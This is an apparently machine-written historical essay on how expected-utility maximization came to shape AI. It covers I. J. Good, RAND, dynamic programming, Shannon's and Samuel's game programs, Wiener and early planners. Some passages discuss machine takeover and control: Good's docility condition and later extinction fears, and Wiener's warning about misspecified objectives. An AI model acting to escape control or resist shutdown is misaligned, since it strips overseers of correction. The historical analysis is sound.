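1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
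3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

None of these steps uses expected utility. The first three are about ability. The fourth could involve an assumption about motives, because a machine able to design a better one might not do so, but its owners could ask for the design. The argument would still work with a machine that met a design target and then stopped, as a thermostat does, if people kept raising the target.

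Good discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that even an egotistical machine could improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment, but he did not attribute the machine's egotism to maximizing anything.

The fourth step is easier to challenge on engineering grounds, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Good came closest to addressing this in his reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence when people could make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation to support this estimate, which also doesn't cover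 how hard the later improvements would be.

Good used expected value when he considered whether people should pay for the machine. C. F. Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good called this amount a keynes and suggested that the machine would be worth a million of them. He doubted that anyone would spend more than about a thousandth of a keynes to build it. On those figures, the project breaks even if its chance of success is one in a billion.

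Good had just admitted, though, that the machine's value could be positive or negative, because it might make the human race redundant. If a bad machine would do as much harm as a good one would do good, and a bad one is more likely, the expected value of succeeding is negative. Even certain success would then not justify the money. His calculation works only if people can probably control the machine, the condition he attached to the fifth step.

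### A neural network with a regulator

Before writing the paper, Good had evaluated the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network, for IBM. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain an artificial neural network with millions of units working at once, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters. He based his account on the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies. An assembly is a large group of neurons that fire together for about half a second, and it corresponds to a single element of consciousness, such as a word.

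Good added subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups that stay active for perhaps ten seconds after the assembly has died down. They retain traces of recent activity and help determine which assembly fires next. His example was a man reciting the digits of π. The man can't tell from the digit 6 alone what comes next, but he can from the sequence 415926, and the traces of those six digits can together set off the assembly for 5.

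In Hebb's original theory, activity might spread until one assembly filled the whole cortex. To prevent this, Good proposed a central region that regulates activity by sending out more inhibiting signals as it rises and encouraging it when it is low. He called this negative feedback, the principle Wiener found in the steam governor.

The machine would learn by positive and negative reinforcement. A connection that helped make a neuron fire would have a small chance of growing stronger, and one that went unused for a time would have a small chance of weakening. Good did not give the machine a utility function or describe it as adding up future rewards.

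Good mentioned the rule of maximizing expected utility only once, in discussing perception. A rational listener who hears a garbled word would use Bayes' theorem to find the probability of each possible word, then take the utilities into account before acting. But Good immediately added that the listener must also allow for the effort of handling the information. Replacing the sound with the most likely word, or with a set of candidates and their probabilities, takes less effort than keeping every detail. Good therefore used Type II rationality to explain why a brain or a machine would not carry out the full calculation.

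Good explained meaning in the same way, as a means of saving storage and connections. If people could express each proposition in a hundred ways, storing its meaning once instead of storing every wording would take a hundredth of the space. Linking two propositions would take one connection instead of 10,000.

### Docility, ethics and a change of mind

Good did not explain how to make the machine docile. Barrat points out that people who quote Good's argument often leave out the condition that the machine be docile, and the opening sentence about survival. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good suggested founding an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines.

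Good brought his decision theory closer to the question of control in a later paper, "Ethical machines". He expected that an ultraintelligent machine could work out a consistent ethics, and gave this as one reason not to fear it. He thought the machine would agree with a Bayesian form of utilitarianism, in which the right act is the one with the greatest expected benefit to everyone. Later writers used the maximizing model that had supported Good's optimism to argue that such machines are dangerous.

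The weak point in this reassurance is the assumption that a machine that knows what is right will do it. Good's consultant might know which decision would be best for the firm and still recommend another. Likewise, a machine could calculate which act a utilitarian would choose while its own utility function ranked another act higher. The axioms of expected utility don't rule this out, because they don't specify what an agent should value.

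Good later lost his optimism. In a biographical note he submitted when he received an award from the IEEE Computer Society in 1998, he recalled his claim that human survival depended on an ultraintelligent machine, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Nobody read the note out at the ceremony, but his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes it.

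## The case that Cold War research institutions spread the model

By the mid-1950s expected utility had strong mathematical support, but many theories with such support never spread beyond the field they began in. The second explanation for its success is that the American military paid for research on decision-making and brought the researchers together.

In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), the historians Paul Erickson, Judy Klein, Lorraine Daston, Rebecca Lemov, Thomas Sturm and Michael Gordin argue that American economists, psychologists and political scientists redefined rationality between the end of the Second World War and the early 1980s. Their publisher, the University of Chicago Press, describes the new picture as "optimizing, formal, algorithmic, and mechanical". *The historical contingency of rationality* (van Dongen, 2014) explains that a rational decision now meant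 one that followed a complete set of rules, which did not depend on who applied them or where. A machine could therefore follow them too.

The six historians formed a working group at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science (MPIWG) in Berlin. The institute attributes the rise of this "Cold War rationality" to lavish funding, new institutions, select summer schools and conferences, and above all the fear of nuclear war.

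Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, goes further, arguing that the new definition removed any need for a decision-maker who understands the problem, and so left no difference in principle between a person and an artificial intelligence. She also doubts that economists would have accepted rational choice theory if the military had not first sponsored game theory. That claim is hard to test. It also concerns game theory and rational choice together, and economists had adopted expected utility well before the 1980s, when Amadae thinks the two triumphed.

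### RAND and its visitors

The RAND Corporation of Santa Monica, California, is the central institution in this case. It started in 1946 as a division of Douglas Aircraft, became an independent nonprofit in 1948, and relied mainly on Air Force funding until 1962. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) calls it the leading center for game theory in those years. Von Neumann advised RAND, and Savage did research under its sponsorship. In 1949 RAND engaged the Cowles Commission, where Marschak worked, to study resource allocation. Norman Dalkey, who suggested the money pump, was also at RAND.

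The economist Kenneth Arrow recalled that his work on social choice began with a military question. At RAND in the summer of 1948, analysts wanted to use game theory to treat the United States and the Soviet Union as players. Players need utility functions, and the philosopher Olaf Helmer told Arrow he wondered in what sense a country has one. Arrow thought economists had already dealt with this, and Helmer asked him to write it up. The result was *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), in which Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a few modest conditions. The proof would not, however, help anyone write down a utility function for the United States.

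Conferences brought in people from other fields. In the summer of 1952, mathematicians, economists and psychologists, among them Marschak and the game theorist John Nash, spent two months in Santa Monica discussing experiments on decision-making. Robert Thrall, Clyde Coombs and Robert Davis published the papers as *Decision Processes* in 1954. Three years later Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa surveyed the field in *Games and Decisions*. Hounshell sees its bibliography as a sign of how much they relied on RAND's work.

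### Planning as optimization

The military also paid for methods of finding the best plan. In 1947 the Air Force set up a group, later named Project SCOOP, to compute its plans quickly. The group's chief mathematician, George Dantzig, developed linear programming, which maximizes a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums of them within limits.

Suppose a squadron has 60 crew-hours and 40 tons of fuel a day to supply two airfields. Each flight uses a ton of fuel. A flight to the northern airfield takes two crew-hours and delivers five tons of cargo, while a flight to the southern one takes one crew-hour and delivers three tons. The squadron could make 30 flights north before running out of crew-hours, delivering 150 tons, or 40 flights south before running out of fuel, delivering 120. It delivers the most, 160 tons, by making 20 flights to each, which uses all the crew-hours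 and fuel. Dantzig's simplex method finds the best plan by starting at one corner of the set of feasible plans and moving to better neighboring corners until none improves the total.

The computers of the time could not handle the Air Force's real problems in this form. Klein writes in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies* that SCOOP's staff broke the problems into simpler models that gave workable but suboptimal plans.

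### Dynamic programming and the Bellman equation

Many decisions come in a sequence, and each one changes the options for the next. Richard Bellman, who gave up a tenured post at Stanford to join RAND in 1952, called his method for such problems "dynamic programming". In *On the Origins of Dynamic Programming*, a passage from his autobiography, Bellman (1984) says he chose the name because he felt he had to shield the work from Charles Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research". The story can't be quite right, because Bellman used the phrase in the title of a 1952 paper and Wilson took office in 1953. Even if it were, it would show only that a sponsor influenced the method's name.

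Bellman's *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) rests on what he named the principle of optimality. Whatever the first state and decision, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the resulting state. A planner can therefore work out what each state is worth and then choose one step at a time.

The standard setting for this is a Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- a set of states, and a set of actions available in each
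- the probability of each next state *s′*, given the present state *s* and the action *a*
- a reward R(*s*, *a*) for taking the action in that state
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. If V(*s*) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can achieve from *s*, then

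V(*s*) = maxₐ [R(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ p(*s′* given *s*, *a*) × V(*s′*)]

This is the Bellman equation. The sum runs over the possible next states.

A hypothetical haulage firm has one truck, which is either sound or worn. Each month the firm chooses how to use it. The discount factor, γ, is 0.8.

| State | Action | Reward | State next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | drive hard | 10 | sound or worn, with equal chances |
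| Sound | drive gently | 5 | sound |
| Worn | repair | −4 | sound |
| Worn | keep driving | 2 | worn |

One way to solve a dynamic programming problem is to guess a policy, calculate its value and look for improvements. Bellman (1953) called searching among policies "approximation in strategy space" in *Computational Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming*.

If the firm starts with gentle driving and no repairs, a sound truck earns 5 every month, so V(sound) = 5 + 0.8 × V(sound), which gives 25. A worn truck earns 2 every month, so the same calculation gives 10. Repairing it would be worth −4 + 0.8 × 25 = 16, so the firm should repair it.

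That decision changes the merits of hard driving. While a worn truck was worth only 10, driving a sound one hard was worth 10 + 0.8 × (12.5 + 5) = 24, less than the 25 from driving gently. Now that a worn truck is worth 16, hard driving is worth 10 + 0.8 × (12.5 + 8) = 26.4, and the firm should switch. Under the new policy of driving hard and repairing,

V(sound) = 10 + 0.4 × V(sound) + 0.4 × V(worn)

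V(worn) = −4 + 0.8 × V(sound)

The solution is V(sound) = 30 and V(worn) = 20. Gentle driving would now be worth 5 + 24 = 29, and leaving the truck worn would be worth 2 + 16 = 18. Neither is an improvement, so the policy is optimal. A firm that looked only at the current month would never pay for a repair.

If the discounted total of rewards is the agent's utility, then this policy maximizes expected utility over the whole future. Savage had thought it ridiculous to choose a complete plan for life in advance, and dynamic programming removes part of the difficulty. Twenty months with two choices each allow more than a million sequences of actions, but working backward from the last month takes only 40 comparisons, one for each of the two states in each month. The saving disappears when there are too many states. A machine with ten gauges, each showing one of ten readings, has ten billion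 possible states.

This gave designers of artificial agents a procedure for computing what to do, which the theorems about consistent preferences had not, though someone still has to supply the rewards.

### Paxson's bombers and the criterion problem

RAND's staff had already learned how hard it could be to choose what to maximize. In the late 1940s the mathematician Edwin Paxson led a huge study of how the Air Force should attack the Soviet Union. Some of his colleagues hoped it would begin a complete mathematical science of warfare. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts, 2017) describes how Paxson's team took the amount of bomb material and a four-year budget as fixed, and looked for the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in a first strike. Their report of March 1950 covered some 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber and ranked them by damage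 for a fixed cost, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per crew lost.

The best choice on these measures was a cheap turboprop, an aircraft whose jet engine turns a propeller. The Air Force had already ordered 87 jet bombers and wanted more. Its officers hated the study. Most of them were pilots, who like fast aircraft, so their dislike is weak evidence against it, but they also had better objections. Paxson's team had assumed a single strike, so the analysis gave no credit for bombers that came home and could fly again. The team had also assumed small budgets, and staff at the Air Force's own university argued that jets would be more efficient with more money. The Korean War began that June, and the defense budget passed $47 billion for fiscal 1951, after President Truman had tried to hold it to $14.3 billion for fiscal 1950. Hounshell adds that the study didn't account for how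 little bomb material the country had, although the problem as Watts quotes it treats the supply as fixed.

Some of the problems were factual errors. In one kind of air combat, Paxson's model gave a fighter a 60 percent chance of shooting down a bomber, when the figure from the Second World War was 2 percent. Better data would have corrected that, but the team would still have had to judge whether damage in one strike was the right thing to maximize.

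RAND's economists called this the criterion problem. In January 1951 six of them, including their department head Charles Hitch, wrote that choosing the best system would take a "Social Utility function" that nobody had or knew how to derive. They also objected to using ratios. Roland McKean later illustrated the point with one bombing system that destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and another that destroys 200 for $50 billion. The first destroys more per dollar, but buying it "might merely invite and lose a war inexpensively". This objection applies to damage per pound or per crew lost, but not to damage at a fixed cost, because dividing every score by the same number does not change the ranking.

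Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that analysts usually chose the first plausible criterion that came to mind. In *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis*, Hitch (1955) compared working with a bad criterion to "answering the wrong question". He knew the expected-utility rule and granted that it avoids the recklessness of maximizing an average outcome. But he thought analysts could rarely assign objective utilities to the outcomes of a war, and that averages of any kind suited a contest with nature better than one with an intelligent enemy. Relying on best guesses was no safer, because if an analyst makes ten independent guesses, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 0.6 percent.

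Hitch's own advice was modest. He thought analysts should look for a system that does well whether or not, say, overseas bases are available. If no such system exists, they should work out what insurance against disaster would cost and let the Air Force decide whether to buy it. They should also tackle smaller problems, for which a sensible criterion is easier to find.

Sometimes the remedy was to change the question. The Air Force asked RAND where to put overseas bases for its bombers. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) considered each base's distance from its targets, but also its distance from the places where the enemy could launch an attack on it. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases only for refueling. Watts reports that their advice saved a billion dollars in construction.

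Paxson's study is an early example of carefully optimizing a badly chosen objective. It did limited harm because its readers could reject it, a check that would have been missing if a machine had acted directly on the same score.

### Influence or coincidence?

The criterion problem also counts against a simple version of the historians' thesis, because some of the sharpest criticism of optimization came from inside RAND. RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* compares skill with models to good penmanship, which helps a novelist but is no formula for a novel. Thomas's *Rational Action*, a history of these fields in Britain and America, finds that some people in them wanted to improve policy directly, while others theorized about what makes one decision more rational than another. An analyst could use a formal model without supposing that it captured reason itself.

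This is a good objection to the idea that everyone at RAND believed in mechanical reason, at least after Paxson's failure, but a weaker one to the idea that RAND spread the model. The same RAND lecture says that the techniques for manipulating a model are the easiest part to explain and pass on, "cook-book fashion". Bellman's equation would therefore have been much easier to put in a textbook than Hitch's warnings about judgment.

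A more serious difficulty is that the military also funded rivals of the maximizing model. From 1949 the Air Force paid for research on planning at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where Herbert Simon was a professor. The sponsors wanted rules that a manager could set up in a few hours with a desk calculator and a clerk could update in five minutes a month. Klein traces two opposed theories to this work. One was rational expectations, which brought optimization into the study of whole economies. The other was Simon's bounded rationality, which holds that people with limited time and knowledge settle for an option that is good enough. Simon went on to write early AI programs with Allen Newell of RAND. RAND also employed Daniel Ellsberg, whose examples posed a problem for Savage's theory. Even cybernetics owed something to the military, since Wiener had spent part of the war working on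 how to aim anti-aircraft guns.

A program that stops at "good enough" is as formal, algorithmic and mechanical as one that maximizes. The sponsors' demand for computable rules therefore helps explain why decision theory came to look like something a machine could do, but not why the machine should be a maximizer. Van Dongen finds a similar gap in *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*. Game theory had very few practical successes, and he thinks the book largely fails to explain why people expected it to work so widely. He suggests that officials may have liked the hawkish conclusions of men such as von Neumann, but admits that he has not substantiated this.

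Historians of physics have had the same argument. As Hounshell recounts, Paul Forman held that military funding changed the content of American physics, while critics of a later book with a similar argument replied that nobody had shown how science would otherwise have developed. There is some evidence on this question for linear programming, because the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out a version of it in 1939, before RAND or the Cold War existed, while studying production in a plywood factory. Weintraub (2017), in *Game theory and cold war rationality*, warns against the opposite mistake of telling the history of economics as steady progress that owed nothing to time, place or person.

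To show influence, a historian would need contracts, letters or drafts in which a researcher took up a maximizing model because a sponsor or a RAND colleague asked for one. Klein's history of the Carnegie contracts comes close, as does Arrow's story, though he told it decades later. Citations can also help. *The theory of dynamic programming* cites "Stochastic Games", by Bellman's RAND colleague Lloyd Shapley, but that shows only that ideas moved within RAND. For AI, the most useful citations would be in the papers where researchers first chose to model an agent as a maximizer. Work on learning from reward meets this test, since it uses Bellman's equation under his name. The case would be weaker for any program whose author began scoring options and picking the highest without having read decision theory.

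## The case from programming: game programs that score positions and pick the best

The third explanation comes from engineering. A program that must choose among several options needs some way to compare them, and computers are good at comparing numbers. Claude Shannon, the Bell Labs mathematician who founded information theory, relied on this in an early plan for a chess program, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The computers he had in mind could check which of two stored numbers was larger and choose their next step accordingly. If every legal move has a score, a program can repeat this check to find the highest-scoring move.

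A program doesn't always need scores. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could win with a king and rook against a lone king, because the rules for winning that ending are simple enough to write down in full. Shannon also considered a table listing the right move for every position, but chess has about 10⁴³ positions, too many to list. A computer couldn't follow every line of play to its end either, because there are around 10¹²⁰ of them. The engineering argument for scores is therefore strongest for problems like chess, where nobody can list the right answers and the machine can't calculate them exactly.

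### Shannon's formula and the minimax tree

Shannon noticed that most chess maxims, such as "put rooks on open files", are really claims about which positions are good. He turned some of them into an evaluation function. Each side gets 9 points for its queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn and 200 for the king, so that losing the king outweighs everything else. A side loses half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move. The score of a position is White's total minus Black's.

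Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop and a pawn, which adds 5 − 3 − 1 = 1 to White's score. White also has one more doubled pawn than Black, which subtracts 0.5, and six more legal moves, which add 0.6, so the position scores 1.1. Shannon described the smaller weights as his own rough estimates and gave the formula only as an illustration.

A program that chose the move with the highest immediate score would blunder. If White's queen takes a defended pawn, White is a pawn ahead until Black takes the queen. The program must therefore consider Black's replies and assume that Black will choose the one with the lowest score. In this made-up example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each.

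| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes defended pawn | −8, 1, 1 | −8 |
| Rook to open file | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Pawn advances | −0.2, 0, 0.1 | −0.2 |

White moves the rook because 0.3 is the highest of the three minimums. This method is called minimax. To look further ahead, the program starts with the scores at the end of each line and works backward, taking the lowest score on Black's turns and the highest on White's. Dynamic programming also works backward from the end.

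A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking ahead three moves for each side leads to roughly a billion positions. A program that evaluated each one in a millionth of a second, a speed Shannon thought very optimistic, would still need more than 16 minutes per move. He called this exhaustive method type A and proposed a type B program that would ignore unpromising moves and follow captures and checks until the position settled down.

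Shannon had read some of the theory behind the first two explanations. He cited von Neumann and Morgenstern for the result that every chess position is either a forced win for one side or a draw with correct play. Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had sketched a similar chess machine in *Cybernetics* in 1948, two years before Shannon's paper appeared, and also mentioned von Neumann. Wiener's machine looks a few moves ahead and chooses a play with "the maximum valuation", in a passage quoted in *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs* (Newell and Simon, 1964).

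The programming explanation isn't fully independent of the history of game theory. But neither Shannon nor Wiener needed the axioms of expected utility, and Shannon took his piece values from chess players.

### Samuel's program learns its weights

Shannon thought the main weakness of his design was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes. He imagined a second program that would change the weights based on the results of games, but doubted that the methods then available were practical. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) showed that a program could do this.

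Arthur Samuel's program ran on an IBM computer and used minimax with a weighted sum of features that was much like Shannon's formula. To improve the weights, Samuel had two versions play each other. Version A changed its weights after every move, while version B kept its weights fixed during a game. If A won, B adopted A's weights. If A did badly, the program changed A's weights more drastically and tried again.

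Version A could find errors in its scoring formula before a game ended. Each search produced a second score for the current position, based on where play was likely to lead. If the formula scored the position at 2 and the search scored it at 5, the formula's score was probably too low, and the features that favored the machine should have counted for more. Samuel reported that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours of play to beat the person who had programmed it. Good amateurs called the program "tricky but beatable".

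Samuel himself set the sign of the formula's most important term, the machine's advantage in pieces, rather than letting the program learn it. If he had reversed the sign, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and learning would have made it better at losing them. He described this sign as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task.

Samuel also found that high scores alone did not make the program finish a game. With two kings against one, nearly every position is winning, so every move the program considered led to a winning score, and the scores did not distinguish quick wins from slow ones. Samuel solved this by reducing the size of a score slightly for each move needed to reach it. The program then chose quicker wins when it was ahead and slower losses when it was behind. The discount factor in a Markov decision process has a similar effect.

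In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel replaced the weighted sum with tables that could represent combinations of features, and found that the tables worked much better. The program still chose moves by their scores.

### A chess program that stopped at "good enough"

A program can use scores without looking for the highest one. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built a chess program in the late 1950s that accepted the first move it found that was good enough. *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (Newell, Shaw and Simon 1988, a reprint of their 1958 paper) contrasts it with earlier work, including a program that calculated minimax values and played the best move.

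Suppose a program examines moves scoring 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, in that order, and plays the first one above 0.3. It plays the second move and never examines the third. A maximizer would examine all three and play the third. Both programs need scores, so the simplest form of the engineering argument explains why programmers used scores but not why they had their programs maximize them.

The good-enough rule saves time and is closer to how people play. Newell and Simon thought that a human player rarely considers more than 100 positions before moving, while chess programs of the time examined anywhere from 50 to 800,000. More recently, *Complexity and Satisficing* tested a model of good-enough choice on hundreds of millions of moves by experienced players. The results fit the model and led the researchers to reject maximization.

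The design did not catch on. The program played poorly, but this is weak evidence against its stopping rule, because the program also examined very few positions and nobody seems to have tested it with and without the rule.

A better reason is that programmers found a way to save time without choosing a worse move. Alpha-beta pruning skips replies that cannot affect the minimax choice. In the example above, suppose the program scores the rook move first and finds that it guarantees 0.3. If the first reply it scores to the pawn advance gives −0.2, it can reject that move without scoring the other two replies. If it also starts with Black's capture of the queen when scoring the remaining move, it scores only five of the nine positions and still finds the best move. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Newell and Simon were among several researchers who invented this technique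 independently.

Faster computers also favored exhaustive search. The programmers of Chess 4.0, a leading program of the 1970s, had grown dissatisfied with how their earlier program picked out plausible moves. The Chess Programming Wiki quotes them as saying they "dumped selective searching", and they went back to considering every move. This changed which moves the program examined, not when it stopped, but it removed much of the pressure to settle for an early answer.

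Chess is also a contest, so no fixed standard of play is good enough against an opponent who keeps improving, whereas a room at 20°C is warm enough whatever the neighbors do. Researchers who judged programs by their results against other programs were therefore likely to favor maximizers. A contributor to *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), a discussion at an AI conference, complained that the link between speed and playing strength encouraged small gains in speed over long-term work, such as programs that learn. Because chess suited maximizing, its success there doesn't show that it would be better for running a power station.

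### Minimax is not expected utility

Minimax scores a move by the opponent's best reply, while expected utility weights each possible reply by its probability, so the two rules can pick different moves. In the earlier example, the queen can take a defended pawn. Against a beginner who fails to recapture 19 times out of 20, that move has an average score of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−8) = 0.55. The rook move can't score more than 0.5, so a program that maximized the average would take the pawn.

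Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, criticized the assumption of a perfect opponent. He pointed out that Admiral Nelson won battles by correctly judging how inexperienced his enemies were. If Nelson had assumed they would use the best possible strategy, he might have ended up in a long and indecisive fight.

Minimax uses only the order of the scores, so replacing 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 with 3, 40 and 500 doesn't change which move it picks, as long as all the scores stay in the same order. Averages also depend on the spacing between scores.

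Shannon noted that chess, unlike backgammon, has no element of chance once the players have decided who goes first. A backgammon program must average each move's score over the possible dice rolls. Suppose a safe move scores 2, while a risky one leaves a piece where the opponent can hit it by rolling a 1 on either die, which happens on 11 of the 36 possible rolls. If a hit scores −10 and a miss scores 8, the risky move averages (11 × −10 + 25 × 8) ÷ 36 = 2.5, so the program should choose it.

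A programmer can give these scores a clear meaning by making each one the probability of winning from that position. The average over the possible dice rolls is then the overall probability of winning. If a win has a utility of 1 and a loss 0, a program that picks the move with the highest average is maximizing expected utility. Programming games with dice thus leads to the rule that decision theorists had defended, though chess and checkers programs could do without it.

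### What a game leaves out

An evaluation function differs from a utility function even when both assign a number to a position. Shannon's 9 points for a queen roughly estimate how much a queen helps a player win. A program using his formula would give up its queen if its search found a checkmate. Samuel explained that a program able to look far enough ahead would only need to check whether it was still in the game. The piece count and the other terms were substitutes for looking that far ahead. More computing power could make them unnecessary, but the program would still need the goal of winning.

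In Markov decision process terms, the evaluation function is an estimate of V, the value of a state, and the reward comes from winning. A program with a limited search acts on that estimate, so it may capture material even when doing so loses the game.

Games also come with what Savage and the analysts at RAND found hard to supply. The rules define the possible states and actions, so the programmer doesn't have to choose a small world, and they define winning, which removes the criterion problem. Shannon and Samuel both picked games partly for this reason. Samuel required an activity with a definite goal and known rules, and added that many economically important problems did not have known rules.

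A chess program can favor moves that gain mobility and material because these help it win, but no legal move gives it more computing power or stops anyone from switching it off, and the game ends. Success at chess is therefore good evidence that scoring and search work when someone has already specified the problem, but much weaker evidence about an agent that acts in the wider world. AIXI, a later mathematical model of an ideal agent, extends this kind of search to every computable environment.

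### Wiener's warning about scores

Wiener quickly saw the danger of moving from games to the world. In his 1960 article, based on a December 1959 lecture, he discussed IBM's checkers program and was struck that after 10 to 20 hours it could beat the man who had programmed it. He did not name Samuel, but Newell and Simon say that Wiener switched his examples from chess to checkers because Samuel's program was so effective.

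Wiener expected that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such machines could not learn from real wars, so they would have to practice on war games with rules for scoring a victory. If the rules did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" in a war that destroyed the country. A reversed sign in the scoring of Samuel's checkers program would cause the same problem, since practice makes a program better at whatever raises its score.

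Wiener's other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned he should have stopped it six months earlier. A factory that kept its stock at a target level would have stopped by itself, though Wiener did not propose this. He concluded that when people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

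Wiener's warning was therefore already about a machine that seeks a high score, although it came from cybernetics and did not rely on expected-utility theory. He applied cybernetics to the people in charge, writing that human control is itself a feedback process and that having the power to stop a machine is not enough. He compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no feedback from them about his position.

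## How AI planning moved from logical goals to expected utility

Outside games, early AI programs seldom maximized anything. Each had a goal condition that was either met or not, and it stopped once it found a way to meet that condition. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian credit the underlying definition of rationality to John McCarthy and Allen Newell. Under this definition, an agent should take any action it believes is sure to achieve one of its goals. Russell and Subramanian write that this was AI's theoretical foundation, if it had one at all.

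### Goals as conditions

In the late 1950s Newell, Shaw and Simon, whose chess program stopped at "good enough", built the General Problem Solver. It compares the present state with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks up an action that reduces that kind of difference. If the program can't take the action yet, making it possible becomes a new goal. Newell and Simon gave the example of a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery, so he must first get a repair shop to replace it.

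The program worked to reduce this difference and stopped when none was left, much as a thermostat does with its error. The General Problem Solver was therefore closer to a regulator than to a maximizer, although it planned its actions in advance. Newell and Shaw both worked at RAND, so RAND also helped produce a leading alternative to the maximizer.

In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute published STRIPS, a planner for the institute's robot, Shakey. STRIPS describes the world as a list of facts, and each action by the facts it requires, makes false and makes true. *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II* (Feldman and Sproull, 1977) uses this style of description for a standard puzzle, in which a hungry monkey can reach some hanging bananas only by standing on a box.

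| Action | Requires | Makes false | Makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to box | monkey on floor | monkey's old position | monkey at box |
| Push box under bananas | monkey at box, box pushable | old positions of both | both under bananas |
| Climb box | monkey at box, box climbable | monkey on floor | monkey level with bananas |
| Eat | monkey at bananas, bananas edible | bananas edible | monkey fed |

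The goal is the single fact that the monkey is fed. These four actions, in this order, form a valid plan because each one establishes any conditions the next one still requires, and the last one achieves the goal.

Planners of this kind did use some numbers. STRIPS, for example, could use the number of steps in a plan to guide its search, but any plan that reached the goal counted as a success, regardless of its length.

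### The hungry monkey

Suppose there are four boxes in the room. The monkey can get fed using any of them, so the goal provides no reason to use a near box instead of a far one. Now suppose some are cardboard and will collapse, and the monkey can't tell which. No plan is sure to work, so McCarthy and Newell's rule doesn't recommend any action.

Goals can also conflict. If the monkey wants to be fed and to avoid a long walk, and the only sound box is far away, a planner that must satisfy both conditions will fail. A programmer could add a rule about which goal to give up. But as Feldman and Sproull point out, such a program needs rules for every combination of goals and circumstances, and a new option may mean rewriting many of them.

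They instead gave eating a value of 200 and each action a cost. With one of the boxes, walking costs 13, pushing 36, climbing 20 and eating 5, so success is worth 200 − 74 = 126. If the box collapses, the monkey has spent 69 and gained nothing. With an 80 percent chance that the box is wooden, the plan's expected utility is

0.8 × 126 + 0.2 × (−69) = 87

The same arithmetic can show how to improve the plan. If the monkey clears away a collapsed box and tries another, the expected utility rises to 96. A free and perfect test of each box would raise it to 121. In the original plan, which has no second try, thumping the box is a perfect test with a utility penalty of 10, and it raises the expected utility only from 87 to 88. Looking at the box from across the room has a penalty of 20 and gives the right answer nine times in ten. It lowers the expected utility to 69, so the monkey should skip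 it. Good's theorem about free information doesn't apply to thumping or looking, because neither is free.

Feldman and Sproull's reasons for using a utility function bear on why the maximizer spread. They thought the best argument might be that choices are often numerical, because people want the cheapest, fastest or strongest option. They supported this engineering argument with decision theory's central theorem, which they cited to reassure readers that using a single number would not rule out the best strategy.

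Military money does not explain their choice, because the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which helped pay for their work, had also paid for Shakey. NASA funded related work at the same institute. *Research and Applications Artificial Intelligence*, by Raphael, Duda and colleagues, describes that work as a new system for a robot that plans and learns. Fikes and Nilsson helped develop the system.

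A few other researchers had similar ideas. Walter Jacobs and Maxine Kiefer wrote a 1973 conference paper titled "Robot Decisions Based on Maximizing Utility". *Decision Analysis for an Experimental Robot with Unreliable Sensors* (Coles, 1975) describes a Berkeley robot called Jason that faced a version of the monkey's problem. Jason compared the expected cost of acting at once with that of first gathering information from sensors that might be wrong.

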